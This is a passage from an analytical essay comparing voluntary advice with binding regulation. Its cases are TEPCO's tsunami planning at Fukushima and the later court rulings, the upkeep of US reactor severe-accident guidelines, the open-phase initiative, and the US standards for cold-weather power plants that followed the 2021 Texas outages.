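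### The tsunami estimates

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. TEPCO applied it voluntarily and raised its estimate for Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 metres to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. It then raised some pumps and made some buildings more watertight. No rule required these preparations, but the regulator did not review the work. TEPCO's calculation assumed that no tsunami would start in the ocean trench directly off Fukushima, because there was no record of a large one there.

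Five months later a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, contradicted this assumption in a published forecast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the trench, including the part off Fukushima. TEPCO could see that the forecast would mean designing for a higher tsunami, but it left the matter to the civil engineers' society, which was about to start work on probabilistic methods.

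The Commission's 2006 seismic guide was the next chance to set a tsunami height for plant design, but its one sentence on tsunamis did not specify one. In September 2006 the regulator, by then the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told companies to check their existing plants against the guide. It let them report first on ground shaking and leave tsunamis to a final report. The 2007 earthquake then delayed the checks, and TEPCO had still not submitted the final report for Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami struck.

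The guide also introduced "residual risk", the danger from shaking stronger than the design basis. Companies were supposed to estimate this risk and make it as low as reasonably achievable. Some experts hoped this would revive the work on accident management, because it would bring external events into the assessments. According to Hirano, no company had reported on its residual risk by March 2011.

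Even so, the guide changed what TEPCO's engineers did. The civil engineers who handled tsunamis concluded that they would have to use the official forecast to pass the regulator's check. This is known mainly from testimony and documents in later trials, which Okuyama draws on. The guide gave no wave height, but the prospect of a review led a TEPCO subsidiary to calculate one in the spring of 2008. It found that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, where the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level.

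On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old design height for the time being and ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast. Toshiaki Sakai, who managed the tsunami engineers, saw this as buying time. Another manager later told prosecutors that he thought it unrealistic to prepare for 15.7 metres, and admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for setting the figure aside. TEPCO did not formally commission the study until June 2009.

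The missing criterion became a practical obstacle in July 2009, when Sakai's group wanted the company's other engineers to start on countermeasures. A colleague who dealt with equipment asked Sakai whether he could really take busy manufacturers "an issue with an undetermined tsunami water level". Sakai conceded the point. The mechanical and electrical engineers needed a height before they could design anything, the tsunami engineers could not give them one until the society had finished, and NISA had set none. TEPCO formed a working group on countermeasures only in August 2010.

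NISA had some knowledge of the problem. TEPCO says that it showed the agency an estimate of 8 to 9 metres in September 2009, based on a tsunami that struck the coast in 869. On 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, TEPCO presented another estimate, of more than 10 metres. The company regarded both as hypothetical and took no measures based on them.

### What the company could have done at low cost

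TEPCO's managers mostly considered how to keep the water out altogether, and estimated that a flood embankment would cost several tens of billions of yen. TEPCO concedes that this focus was too narrow, and that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power might have prevented the worst of the accident. The concession is somewhat more credible because it went against the company's interest. In June 2012, TEPCO's former management had maintained that employees could not have imagined such a tsunami, and some departments fought the publication of the later account.

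Japan Atomic Power responded differently to the same guide. Between December 2008 and September 2009, it spent 33 million yen fitting flood protection, including watertight doors, to buildings at its Tokai Daini plant, down the coast from Fukushima. The wave that reached Tokai Daini in 2011 was much lower than the one at Fukushima Daiichi, so the plant's survival does not prove that the doors would have saved it. But the work shows that a company could act on the 2006 guide without a stated wave height, and could install protection cheaply in less than a year.

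Okuyama reports, drawing on the 2019 criminal judgment, that by the end of 2010 TEPCO engineers may have known that the chance of a wave above the 10-metre ground level was only slightly below one in 10,000 per year. That is several thousand times the containment-failure figures TEPCO had published. Some TEPCO engineers also took it for granted that a wave one metre above the ground would knock out both AC and DC power.

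A rough calculation shows how much the choice of measure mattered. Suppose the accident would cost 10 trillion yen and had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss would then be 1 billion yen a year. A wall that cost 40 billion yen and removed the whole risk would take 40 years to pay for itself. Watertight doors and spare power supplies that cost 1 billion yen and halved the risk would take two years. The figures are illustrative, and a company that could not pay the full damages would expect to lose less itself. But they suggest that TEPCO could reasonably have doubted that the wall was worth building and still found the cheaper measures well worth buying.

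According to TEPCO, its staff did not propose tsunami measures because they assumed that only perfect protection would satisfy the regulator and the towns near the plant, and that admitting any need for such measures would amount to saying that the plant was unsafe. A clear design criterion might have helped, because a company can spend money to meet an official standard without admitting a fault of its own.

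### Whether a binding rule would have changed the outcome

The failure of voluntary measures at Fukushima does not show that binding ones would have worked. NRC staff declined to claim that American rules, which had their own gaps on flooding, would have prevented the accident. The United States did more to look for weaknesses. In 1991 the NRC asked every licensee to examine how external events such as earthquakes, fires, high winds and floods could cause a severe accident at its plant, and to report what it found. NISA never required a probabilistic assessment of external events. TEPCO notes that the American measures against terrorism closely resembled what its crews had to improvise in 2011, such as injecting water from fire engines and running instruments from temporary batteries. American rules might therefore have slowed the accident without preventing it.

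One rival explanation is that Japanese officials and companies did not believe a severe accident could happen. In its 1992 decision, the Commission described the risk as so low that such an accident could not occur from an engineering viewpoint. The Government of Japan says it left accident management to voluntary effort because of this belief. If so, the belief explains both why officials chose advice over rules and why the preparations were weak. A rule written in 1992 by people with this belief would probably have covered the same internal events as the advice. Guideline 27 supports this, since companies treated it as binding and it excused them from planning for a long blackout.

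Disbelief is a less convincing explanation for 2008. By then TEPCO's tsunami engineers expected to have to build defences, and they still did after Muto's decision. Managers could overrule them because no official had set a height or enforced a deadline. A rule that did both would have stopped managers from waiting for another study, but it would have had to rest on the 2002 forecast, which many engineers and officials did not yet accept.

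Others blame the regulator's dependence on the industry. The Japanese parliament's investigation, which Okuyama quotes, concluded in 2012 that TEPCO had great influence over the regulators and then passed responsibility back to them. NISA was also part of the agency that planned the national energy supply. The companies had negotiated the scope of the 1992 programme and successfully resisted a rule. On 3 March 2011 TEPCO asked officials to change the wording of a new earthquake forecast, and a revised draft five days later included a caveat about insufficient data. TEPCO insists it only wanted the text to be accurate. A regulator under this kind of influence would probably write weak rules as well as weak advice, so making the advice binding would not have been enough.

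Events after the accident suggest that an order before it could have achieved a good deal. On 30 March 2011 NISA directed companies to obtain power-supply vehicles and pumps, protect buildings against flooding and write procedures for a total loss of power. By 6 May it had confirmed that every nuclear power station except Onagawa and the two Fukushima stations had taken the immediate measures. The companies took about five weeks to do what they had not done in the nine years since 2002. Admittedly, three reactors had just melted down, and the companies needed public consent to keep running their own. But the speed shows that neither cost nor technical difficulty had been the real obstacle to buying portable equipment.

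The Japanese evidence suggests that the lack of a penalty mattered less than the lack of a stated level of protection, a deadline and a reviewer willing to reject a poor answer. The design guides had a reviewer, but they left out the events that mattered or got them wrong. The accident-management programme had a reviewer until 2003 and improved slowly during that time. A binding rule without a stated level, a deadline or such a reviewer would probably have failed too, though a rule makes it easier for a regulator to insist on all three.

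### What the courts decided

Japanese courts later had to decide whether the 2002 earthquake forecast, which was only an official scientific opinion, had obliged anyone to act. They have disagreed, but the higher courts have mostly ruled for the defendants.

In March 2017 the Maebashi District Court awarded partial compensation to people who had fled the accident and sued TEPCO and the state. The judges thought that simple changes could have prevented the accident, such as raising the openings for the air supply or putting generators and switchgear on higher ground. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held, by three votes to one, that the state was not liable in this case and three similar ones. The majority reasoned that an order to TEPCO would probably have led to a seawall designed for the wave in the 2008 estimate, and that the much larger tsunami of 2011 would have flooded the plant anyway.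 It therefore did not have to decide whether the forecast had created a duty to act. The dissenting judge thought that the state could have required watertight buildings as well.

A month later, however, the Tokyo District Court found the forecast reliable enough to require a response. Ruling in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders, it ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025, holding that the forecast had not given the executives sufficient grounds to foresee such a tsunami.

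In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives, including Muto, of professional negligence. The court found the forecast not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down, which it considered the only sure way to have avoided the accident. The Tokyo High Court agreed in January 2023, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another executive; the third had died. Criminal convictions require stronger proof than civil judgments, so these acquittals do not show that TEPCO acted prudently.

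These decisions make personal liability look remote to a manager who receives an official warning with no rule attached. Japanese law does make the company operating a nuclear plant pay for damage without proof of fault. But the damage from the accident far exceeded what TEPCO could pay, and the government had to take a majority of its shares. The case matches Shavell's account of the judgment-proof firm quite closely.

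### The binding standards of 2013

In June 2012 the Japanese parliament passed a law creating a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The wider reform made severe-accident measures a legal requirement and allowed the regulator to apply new standards to old reactors. The NRA published its *Outline of New Regulatory Requirements For Light Water Nuclear Power Plants* in April 2013. The rules took effect that July and address most of the assumptions that had failed.

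| Subject | Before 2011 | The 2013 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power | Designers could ignore a long loss of alternating current | Procedures must assume the loss of all alternating and permanent direct current |
| Several reactors at once | A reactor without power would borrow it from its neighbour | Crews must be able to respond to severe accidents at every unit together |
| Time without outside help | The design guide gave no duration for a "short-term" blackout | Supplies on site must last seven days, and outside support must be available by the sixth |
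| Location of equipment | Accident-management equipment was on site and exposed to the same event | Companies must disperse mobile equipment and keep it where earthquakes and tsunamis cannot easily reach it |

An inspector can check several of these directly, for example by measuring the fuel in the tanks or counting the spare pumps. The outline also calls for training for night work, bad weather and high radiation, and for practical drills to test whether the emergency organisation is effective. Other requirements depend on judgement. Severe-accident equipment must have "sufficient capacity", and its protection against tsunamis is based on a standard tsunami for the site, so an error in that estimate could still leave a plant exposed. But a company now has to satisfy the NRA before it can run the reactor, so it can no longer leave a tsunami estimate with outside experts for years while it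 keeps the old design height. Some critics say the new rules encourage box-ticking.

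## Adoption without upkeep: accident guidelines at American reactors

American reactor owners received official advice on severe accidents in 1990, two years before Japanese owners did, and by the late 1990s every plant had written guidelines in response. The NRC then left the owners to maintain them. When it sent inspectors in 2011, every plant still had the guidelines, but fewer than half had rules for reviewing them, and about four in ten did not regularly practise using them. Because Japan's programme failed mainly through its narrow scope, the American one is better evidence of what happens to a voluntary measure after a firm adopts it.

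### Two sets of instructions

Operators at an American reactor respond to an emergency with emergency operating procedures, which aim to prevent damage to the core. If those fail and the core starts to overheat, staff turn to the plant's severe accident management guidelines. According to NRC staff, the guidelines aim to stop the core damage from getting worse, keep the containment working as long as possible, and limit the release of radioactive material. Dave Lochbaum, then a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives an example of how the guidelines follow on from the procedures in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Reactors* (2011). The procedures describe several ways to get water into the reactor vessel. If none of them works, the guidelines offer other options, such as flooding the containment until the water is above the top of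 the core.

The shift supervisor directs the emergency procedures from the control room. Once the plant moves to the guidelines, command usually passes to the technical support centre, where engineers and managers gather during an accident.

The emergency procedures are also part of the NRC's binding requirements. Candidates must pass written and simulator tests on them to become licensed operators, but need not know anything about the guidelines. Comparing the two sets is useful because each plant has both and much the same staff use them.

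In a 1990 supplement to one of its general letters, the NRC encouraged owners to write the guidelines, and the industry began a coordinated programme the same year. Stephen Burns, the agency's chairman in 2015, writes in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015) that in 1994 the agency accepted the industry's approach, under which each owner promised to write guidelines for its own plant. He adds that the agency looked at the programme again in 1997 and 1998 and concluded that the programme had met its objectives.

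After that, the guidelines stayed outside routine inspection. Lochbaum, who taught reactor technology at the NRC from March 2009 to March 2010, recalls in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (2016) that he began his class on them by telling future inspectors that they could not inspect the guidelines.

Owners probably adopted the guidelines so uniformly because doing so settled an open question with their regulator. The industry's December 1994 manual was titled *Severe Accident Issue Closure Guidelines*. Once the issue was closed, owners had much less reason to keep the guidelines current, just as pesticide makers lose interest in EPA advice once their products are registered.

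### What the inspectors found in 2011

On 29 April 2011, seven weeks after the tsunami in Japan, the NRC told the inspectors it stations at every plant to examine the guidelines. They finished by 27 May (NRC, 2011), and their results covered all 104 operating reactors.

At each site the inspectors looked for official copies of the guidelines in the technical support centre, the control room, and the emergency operations facility, which manages the wider response. They asked whether the owner's rules required periodic reviews of the guidelines and whether the owner updated them after changes to the plant. They briefly compared the guidelines with the industry's generic guidance. They also interviewed four licensed operators and four people from the support centre about their training and duties, and asked whether the people who would use the guidelines had practised with them.

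The results below are from the NRC's summary, as reprinted by the news site ENEWSPF (2011), except for the figures on retraining and on updates after plant changes, which are from Lochbaum.

| What the inspectors checked | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| The plant has guidelines | 100% |
| The technical support centre has copies | 97% |
| Staff received initial training | 92% |
| The control room has copies | 89% |
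| Staff receive periodic retraining | 77% |
| The owner updates the guidelines after changes to the plant | 75% |
| The emergency operations facility has copies | 71% |
| Periodic drills include the guidelines | 61% |
| The owner's rules require periodic review | 42% |

Lochbaum's own figure for periodic review is 47 per cent, possibly because the inspectors could also answer "partially" and he counted those answers differently. On either figure, owners did best at one-time tasks, such as writing the guidelines and giving staff their first training. They did worse at retraining and updating, which must continue as long as the plant runs, and worse still at drills and reviews.

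*Completion of Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/184* (Lara, 2011) gives detailed answers for plants in the Midwest and shows that practice varied even between plants under the same company rules. Braidwood, Byron and Clinton, all in Illinois, used one corporate procedure for updating the guidelines. Braidwood had made updates between 2002 and 2011 and scheduled exercises at least every six years, while Byron had last updated its guidelines in 1997 and held no periodic exercises. Neither Braidwood nor Byron had incorporated an October 2001 revision of the industry's guidance.

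The Clinton plant had kept up with revisions to the guidelines for its type of reactor. Inspectors watched a drill there on 17 May 2011, but it did not include the licensed operators. Each drill involved only one of the plant's five emergency teams, and the company did not require everyone who might have to use the guidelines to take part in one.

A plant could receive a "yes" from the inspectors despite a serious fault. Byron received one for having a procedure to update the guidelines after plant changes, although the inspectors added that "this procedure is not being followed". The D.C. Cook plant in Michigan received one for keeping copies in its support centre, although two guidelines were missing there and another was out of date. The two missing guidelines covered preventing a hydrogen burn and running the equipment that removes hydrogen, the gas that exploded at Fukushima. The plant's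 rules called for an annual audit of these documents, but the audits covered only random samples, and staff could not find the records of the last audit.

Some of the "no" answers were less serious. Braidwood, Byron and Clinton each received one for the emergency operations facility because the binders there were marked "Information Only". The question covered only controlled copies, which the owner formally keeps current. Lochbaum reports that the Comanche Peak plant in Texas and the Waterford plant in Louisiana had no guidelines in any of the three places, but this is less certain because staff there may have had uncontrolled copies.

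Lochbaum found that a fifth of the answers to the inspectors' eleven questions were negative. Comanche Peak and the Palisades plant in Michigan each had seven negative answers. Only five plants, including Watts Bar in Tennessee, had a positive answer to every question. But he later wrote that the survey also found a fault in Watts Bar's guidelines, which told operators to switch on hydrogen recombiners, devices that remove the gas, even though the owner had stopped testing and maintaining them. If so, a plant could have a positive answer to every question and still be unable to carry out its own guidelines.

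The NRC's *Summary of Observations Temporary Instruction 2515/184* describes the implementation as inconsistent but concludes that none of the observations, taken individually, posed a significant safety issue. A task force that the NRC set up after Fukushima also declined to conclude that the guidelines would have failed in an accident, which is fair because nobody had tested them in one. The inspection could not show that they would have worked either, because it did not ask staff to manage a simulated accident. It also took place just after the three Fukushima meltdowns, so it may have found the plants in better order than usual.

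Some evidence suggests that changes to binding procedures prompted updates to the voluntary guidelines. At D.C. Cook, nothing specifically required staff to check the guidelines after a change to the plant. Yet in February 2007, when the temperature that signals degraded core cooling was raised from 700 to 757 degrees Fahrenheit in the emergency procedures, staff revised the matching guideline too.

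### Vents without a common standard

Hardened vents were also widely adopted, but their design was the problem. In 1989 the NRC sent owners a letter about installing a vent from the wetwell, the part of the containment that holds a large pool of water. By 2011 all the Mark I plants and some Mark II units had installed vents of differing designs. Each owner described its vent in the plant's safety report, but the vent was not a required design feature at the time of the Fukushima accident. An NRC inspector who found a vent that would be hard to open in a blackout therefore had no vent requirement to enforce.

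American emergency procedures, as NRC staff describe them, required operators to start venting before the containment reached its design pressure. This requirement was enforceable, but the equipment needed to meet it was voluntary. If the valves needed alternating current, as some did, operators might have had no easy way to vent during a long blackout.

Owners may have had good reasons to choose different designs, since their plants differed. A rule could have allowed for this by requiring only that operators be able to open the vent without alternating current for a stated number of hours. A voluntary measure could have used the same criterion, which would at least have given owners and inspectors something to test.

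### Binding measures at the same plants

American plants' binding measures for extreme events also had gaps. The station blackout rule of 1988 gave plants four to eight hours of coping time. But according to ENR's *NRC Panel Finds Deficiencies at U.S. Nuclear Powerplants*, officials from the NRC's task force said in June 2011 that some plants were not prepared for a blackout lasting days, like the one at Fukushima. The rule's guide left out floods and earthquakes, which can damage power lines over a wide area and so cause the longest blackouts.

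After September 2001, the NRC pushed owners to plan for large fires and explosions, first through security advisories, then through orders and licence conditions, and eventually through a regulation. The resulting damage-mitigation guidelines explain how to keep the reactor and its spent fuel cool when much of the normal equipment is gone. Unlike the severe accident guidelines, they became part of routine inspection and were checked every three years along with fire protection.

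In the spring of 2011 the NRC also inspected these binding measures. It reported problems with details of the damage-mitigation plans at nine sites, the blackout plans at three and the flood plans at two, but considered that none of the problems undermined a plant's ability to respond. These results look better than those for the voluntary guidelines, which more than half of the plants did not have to review. The comparison is rough because the inspectors asked different questions in the two cases, but it fits the idea that regular inspection improves upkeep.

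The binding measures were no better in scope. The NRC's *Summary of Observations TI 2515 183* records that owners kept some of the equipment for fires and blackouts in places that could flood or were not built to withstand an earthquake, which did not necessarily break any rule. Inspectors also asked how plants would handle a fire or flood combined with an earthquake, which the NRC acknowledged its requirements did not cover. An owner could therefore have complied fully and still lost its emergency pumps in the flood or earthquake that made them necessary.

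In March 2012 the NRC ordered owners to obtain more portable pumps and power supplies and to protect them against floods and other natural hazards. The order gave inspectors specific requirements to check. In 2018, for example, they found that the owner of Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had not ensured that its portable diesel equipment would work across the required temperature range. The NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Summary of Findings* lists the same failure at Indian Point in New York, and no findings at several other north-eastern plants.

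Beaver Valley had also done poorly on the voluntary guidelines. In 2011, according to the NRC, it held no periodic exercises on them and gave its support-centre staff no periodic training, and some of the people interviewed could not explain their duties. Inspectors could only note these faults then, but under the 2012 order they could record a formal finding against the owner.

### Why the commissioners refused a requirement

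The task force recommended in July 2011 that the NRC require severe accident guidelines, partly because of the inspection results. Agency staff agreed and put the requirement into a draft rule in 2015. Their main stated reasons were that Fukushima had shown how uncertain the risk from external events was and that the voluntary programme had not been entirely successful. In August 2015 the commissioners who head the agency removed the requirement from the draft, with three of the four who voted opposing it.

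Burns argued in the NRC voting record that owners had corrected the faults in their guidelines since 2011 and that the industry had updated its generic guidance. The industry also proposed that each owner send the NRC a written commitment to maintain its guidelines, integrate them with the emergency procedures, adopt industry revisions promptly and keep track of changes to the plant. Burns thought a legal requirement would add too little to these measures to be justified. An advisory committee of reactor experts had also warned that a requirement should not draw attention from more important safety work, because the guidelines were so unlikely to be needed.

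Kristine Svinicki, another commissioner, objected to how the staff had justified the requirement. The available risk estimates suggested the guidelines had only a small safety benefit. The staff had relied instead on "defence in depth", the principle of having further protection in case the first layers fail. Svinicki thought that if the agency accepted an unmeasured benefit of this kind, it could justify any safety requirement. She also thought the staff had ignored the agency's policy on voluntary initiatives in their proposal.

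In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans*, the group's Edwin Lyman blamed the agency's cost-benefit method, which he called defective because it left out the true cost of an accident like Fukushima.

An invented example shows where the two sides differed. Suppose a severe accident would cause 100 billion dollars of damage and well-kept guidelines would reduce this by a fifth, or 20 billion. If a reactor has a one in 50,000 chance of such an accident each year, well-kept guidelines are worth 400,000 dollars a year. A rule is worth less than that, because some owners would keep their guidelines in good order without one. Suppose 90 per cent of owners would do so under a rule. The table gives the rule's yearly value per reactor.

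| Yearly chance of a severe accident | 60% keep guidelines up without a rule | 85% keep guidelines up without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |

Burns expected the voluntary programme to improve, which puts him in the right-hand column. The staff gave more weight to its past record and to the chance that floods and earthquakes make accidents more likely than modelled, which puts them in the lower left cell. Lyman's objection would raise all four figures. A requirement that cost 150,000 dollars a year would be worthwhile only in the lower left cell, so people who agreed about what the guidelines do could still disagree about the rule.

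The weakest part of Burns's argument is his confidence that the improvements would last. The NRC had also been satisfied with the programme in 1998, but without routine inspection many owners then neglected it. Byron's guidelines were last updated around the time of the 1998 assessment. Burns seems to have seen the danger, because he and Commissioner William Ostendorff both wanted to keep the guidelines voluntary but inspect periodically whether owners followed them.

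### Inspection without a requirement

The commissioners also removed the draft's design requirements for new reactors, but kept most of the rest. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2015) proposed to turn the orders issued after Fukushima into a regulation for all reactors. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Seeks Comments on Proposed Rule to Ensure Mitigation of Severe Reactor* (2015) reported that owners would have to maintain the means to cool the core and the spent fuel, and to preserve the containment, after an event that disabled all alternating current. The NRC adopted its final rule in August 2019. American plants therefore have binding requirements for preventing a meltdown in a long blackout, but the instructions for managing a meltdown remained a voluntary commitment.

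All the owners sent letters to the NRC with the promised commitments. In them, the owners accepted that inspectors would look at the guidelines from time to time and might assess any "performance deficiencies", but stated that inspectors would not review or approve the strategies or the use of the equipment described in them. Lochbaum objected that inspectors have no performance to find deficient if nothing requires an owner to train staff or hold drills. The industry had written guidance on training and drills, but the four commitments that Burns listed included neither and mostly dealt with keeping documents current.

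The inspection that followed was just as narrow. The NRC's *Plant Modifications* (2019) instructs inspectors to check once at each site, in 2022 or earlier if the owner is ready, that the owner has updated its guidelines to match the industry's latest generic version. Owners have three years or two refuelling outages to make the update, whichever is longer, so the owner of a reactor that refuels every two years may have about four years. The check also replaces one of the minimum of three plant modifications that inspectors would otherwise examine that year.

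This would catch a plant like Byron, which had missed a revision from 2001. It would probably not catch Watts Bar's unmaintained recombiners, because the owner could copy the industry's text correctly and still lack working equipment. It addresses the worst result of the 2011 inspection, the lack of periodic review, but not the next worst, the lack of drills.

### The open-phase initiative

The NRC has more closely supervised another voluntary programme, which addresses a power-supply fault discovered at Byron on 30 January 2012. A plant receives electricity from the grid through three conductors, or phases, and the fault, called an open-phase condition, occurs when one of them breaks. Motors that keep running on the unbalanced supply can overheat. The plant's protective equipment may not detect the fault, in which case the emergency generators do not start.

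At Byron an insulator broke and one conductor fell. The reactor shut down automatically, but its safety equipment stayed connected to the damaged supply, and several pieces of it switched off. Operators took about eight minutes to identify the problem and disconnect the supply by hand, after which the emergency generators started. According to the NRC's *Inspection of the Licensees' Implementation of Industry Initiative* (2026), a few more minutes could have damaged the seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant, which could have let the coolant leak out. Beaver Valley, Nine Mile Point and FitzPatrick had each had a broken phase in the previous decade that nobody noticed for weeks.

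The NRC asked every owner to explain its protection against such faults. In October 2013 the industry told the agency that its chief nuclear officers had agreed that each owner would plan and schedule a fix. The industry moved the completion date to the end of 2018 and later to the end of 2019, almost eight years after the Byron event. In 2019 the industry also allowed owners to leave the new automatic disconnection switched off if a risk assessment supported relying on operators instead. New alarms should help operators respond faster than they did at Byron, but operators there had only a few minutes to spare.

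The NRC accepted these changes but continued to oversee the owners. In 2016 its staff had asked for permission not to penalise certain breaches of the electrical requirements while owners did the work. The commissioners refused in March 2017 and told the staff to verify what each owner had done. The staff were to consider imposing a requirement if an owner's protection was inadequate, and to add periodic checks to the agency's routine inspections.

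Inspectors started with four plants that had chosen different designs, and the staff then compared the results with functional criteria that the NRC had sent the industry in 2014. Owners also had to record the need for protection against open phases in the documents that define their licence obligations, so that the commitment would not depend on managers remembering it. The severe accident guidelines had no comparable backing before 2011.

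The open-phase programme only partly tests voluntary action, because the plants already had binding requirements for reliable power and the commissioners had threatened to add more. In that respect it resembles compliance guidance. It fits the prediction that firms carry out advice more reliably when they expect someone to check the result, although the slipping deadlines suggest that owners still controlled the pace. On 28 August 2026, the NRC extended the inspection instruction's expiry date so that inspectors could apply it to reactors that are restarting.

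## From recommendation to standard: power plants in cold weather

American power plants have faced severe cold both before and after winter preparation became compulsory, which allows a comparison of advice with rules. In 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2021, cold weather shut down many plants whose owners could lawfully ignore federal advice on preparing for it. Binding standards followed, and in the storms of 2025 and 2026 no grid operator had to cut off customers to keep the system running. But grid operators and gas companies also changed how they worked after 2021, so the standards probably explain only part of the improvement.

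The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves reliability standards for the American grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes and enforces them. By 2021 NERC had enforced standards for years, but none required owners to protect power plants against freezing.

### How cold stops a power plant

A power plant can stop in cold weather even when its turbine and generator are sound. The weak points are often the sensing lines, narrow pipes that connect boilers and other equipment to pressure and level instruments. Water in them barely moves, so it freezes easily, and the false reading that results can make the control system shut the unit down. Ice can also block cooling-water intakes, jam the machinery that feeds coal, and build up on wind turbine blades. Gas-fired plants may also run out of fuel because gas wells freeze.

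Winterization means protecting a plant against all this. Owners wrap pipes in insulation and heat trace (electric cable that warms the pipe), put exposed equipment in heated enclosures, and build windbreaks. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* summarises advice from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, to test the heat trace every summer, while there is still time for repairs, and to inspect its control panels every three hours during a cold spell. Heat trace can fail unnoticed, since many plants relied on a single indicator light per circuit and the light can burn out. Most of this work is upkeep that owners have to repeat every year, and many reactor owners had fallen short on that kind of upkeep with their accident guidelines.

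### Ten years of advice

In February 2011 an arctic front crossed Texas and the south-west. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) puts the generation lost in 2011 at 29,700 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of thirty large nuclear units. Grid operators had to disconnect some customers to keep supply and demand in balance. That August, federal investigators recommended ways to prepare plants for winter. NERC's regional bodies repeated the advice at yearly workshops, and NERC published a voluntary guideline on winter readiness.

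The problem recurred in January 2014, when plants in Texas and the central and eastern states lost 19,500 MW and operators again ordered power cuts. In January 2018, plants in the south-central states lost 15,800 MW, but operators avoided power cuts through voluntary reductions in demand. Investigators then again recommended that plants prepare for winter.

These totals can't show whether the advice was helping. The smaller losses in 2014 and 2018 may only mean that those storms put less strain on the plants they reached. The figures also depend on what investigators count. For 2011, the same FERC and NERC report gives another total of 14,702 MW, which covers only the unplanned outages that built up during the storm.

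### February 2021

Between 8 and 20 February 2021, cold and freezing rain hit Texas and the south-central states, where 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, deratings (reductions in output) or failed starts. Operators ordered power cuts of 23,418 MW, the largest in American history, including 20,000 MW in the area of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. In the early hours of 15 February, ERCOT's staff had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW of plants from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole grid. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some of them for four days, and at least 210 people died.

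The remaining cuts were in two neighbouring areas, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the southern part of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO South). Both could import power from the east, where the weather was milder, while Texas could import only just over 1,000 MW.

Most owners had at least written a winterization plan, as advised. FERC and NERC found no plan at 49 units in SPP (15 per cent), 26 in ERCOT (7 per cent) and three in MISO South (4 per cent), which means about nine units in ten had one. The 78 units without plans had a combined capacity of 6,473 MW, about 3 per cent of the 192,818 MW at all the units that had trouble, so missing plans explain very little of the disaster.

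The plans did not ensure that units kept running. In 81 per cent of the freeze-related outages, the temperature was above the unit's stated design temperature, so the unit failed in weather it could withstand according to its owner's figures. These units had a capacity of about 63,000 MW, nearly ten times that of the units without plans.

Neglected heat trace and insulation could produce this result. So could a design temperature that was right only for still, dry air, because wind and freezing rain draw heat out of equipment faster. The investigators recommended that owners account for both. In either case, the temperature in an owner's records was a poor guide to how the unit would perform in the cold.

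Owners who followed the advice would also have had to pay for protection that mostly benefited other people. FERC and NERC cite an estimate by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion. Households and other businesses must have borne most of that. The investigators recommended giving owners a way to recover the cost of retrofits, which suggests they saw the expense as an obstacle.

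Better winterization at the plants would not have prevented every failure. Frozen equipment caused 44.2 per cent of the outages, deratings and failed starts, and natural gas supply problems caused 27.3 per cent. Another 21 per cent were mechanical or electrical failures, which became more common as the temperature fell. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana dropped by more than half at its lowest point. Some of the ordered power cuts made this worse by shutting down gas facilities that supplied power plants.

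### The binding standards

The first federal requirement took effect in April 2023. It required owners to have a cold-weather plan and train staff to use it. Most units already had plans in 2021, so requiring one could not have achieved much by itself. A second standard, EOP-012, goes further by setting a temperature at which each unit must be able to run. FERC (2023) approved the first version in February 2023 but ordered changes. The second version took effect on 1 October 2024 and the third a year later.

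Under the standard, each owner calculates an "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature" for each unit from local weather records, rather than using one temperature for the whole country. According to Power Magazine, 0.2 per cent of the hourly temperatures recorded in December, January and February since the start of 2000 fall below this level.

Suppose an owner did this calculation at the end of February 2025. The record would cover 2,316 winter days, or 55,584 hours, and 0.2 per cent of that is about 111 hours. The owner would rank the hours from coldest to warmest and take the temperature of the 111th. With the invented record below, the design temperature is 8°F (about −13°C).

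| Temperature | Hours at or below it since January 2000 |
|---|---|
| 4°F | 38 |
| 6°F | 70 |
| 8°F | 111 |
| 10°F | 190 |

Suppose the next winter brings 45 more hours at or below 6°F. The record grows to 57,744 hours, and 0.2 per cent of that is 115. The record now has 115 hours at or below 6°F, so the design temperature drops to 6°F. The owner might not have to adopt the new figure for several years, because NERC's *EOP-012-3* requires the calculation only once every five calendar years.

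An inspector can check this figure against public weather data, which nobody could do with the single sentence on tsunamis in Japan's 2006 guide. But the method relies on past weather, much as TEPCO's original tsunami height relied on past waves, and it allows for some failures. The standard's 0.2 per cent of winter hours averages about four hours a year, and these hours tend to fall in the same storm. In December 2022 the temperature in Knoxville, Tennessee, was below the design level for about five hours, rose slightly, and then fell below it for another 20. A unit that only just met the standard could have stopped for those 25 hours without its owner breaking the rule.

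If a unit fails to perform at its design temperature, the standard also requires its owner to draw up a corrective action plan. The third version gives owners 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new equipment, so some of the work may not be finished until near the end of the decade. Units that start commercial operation from October 2027 must meet their design temperature on the first day.

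### Exemptions

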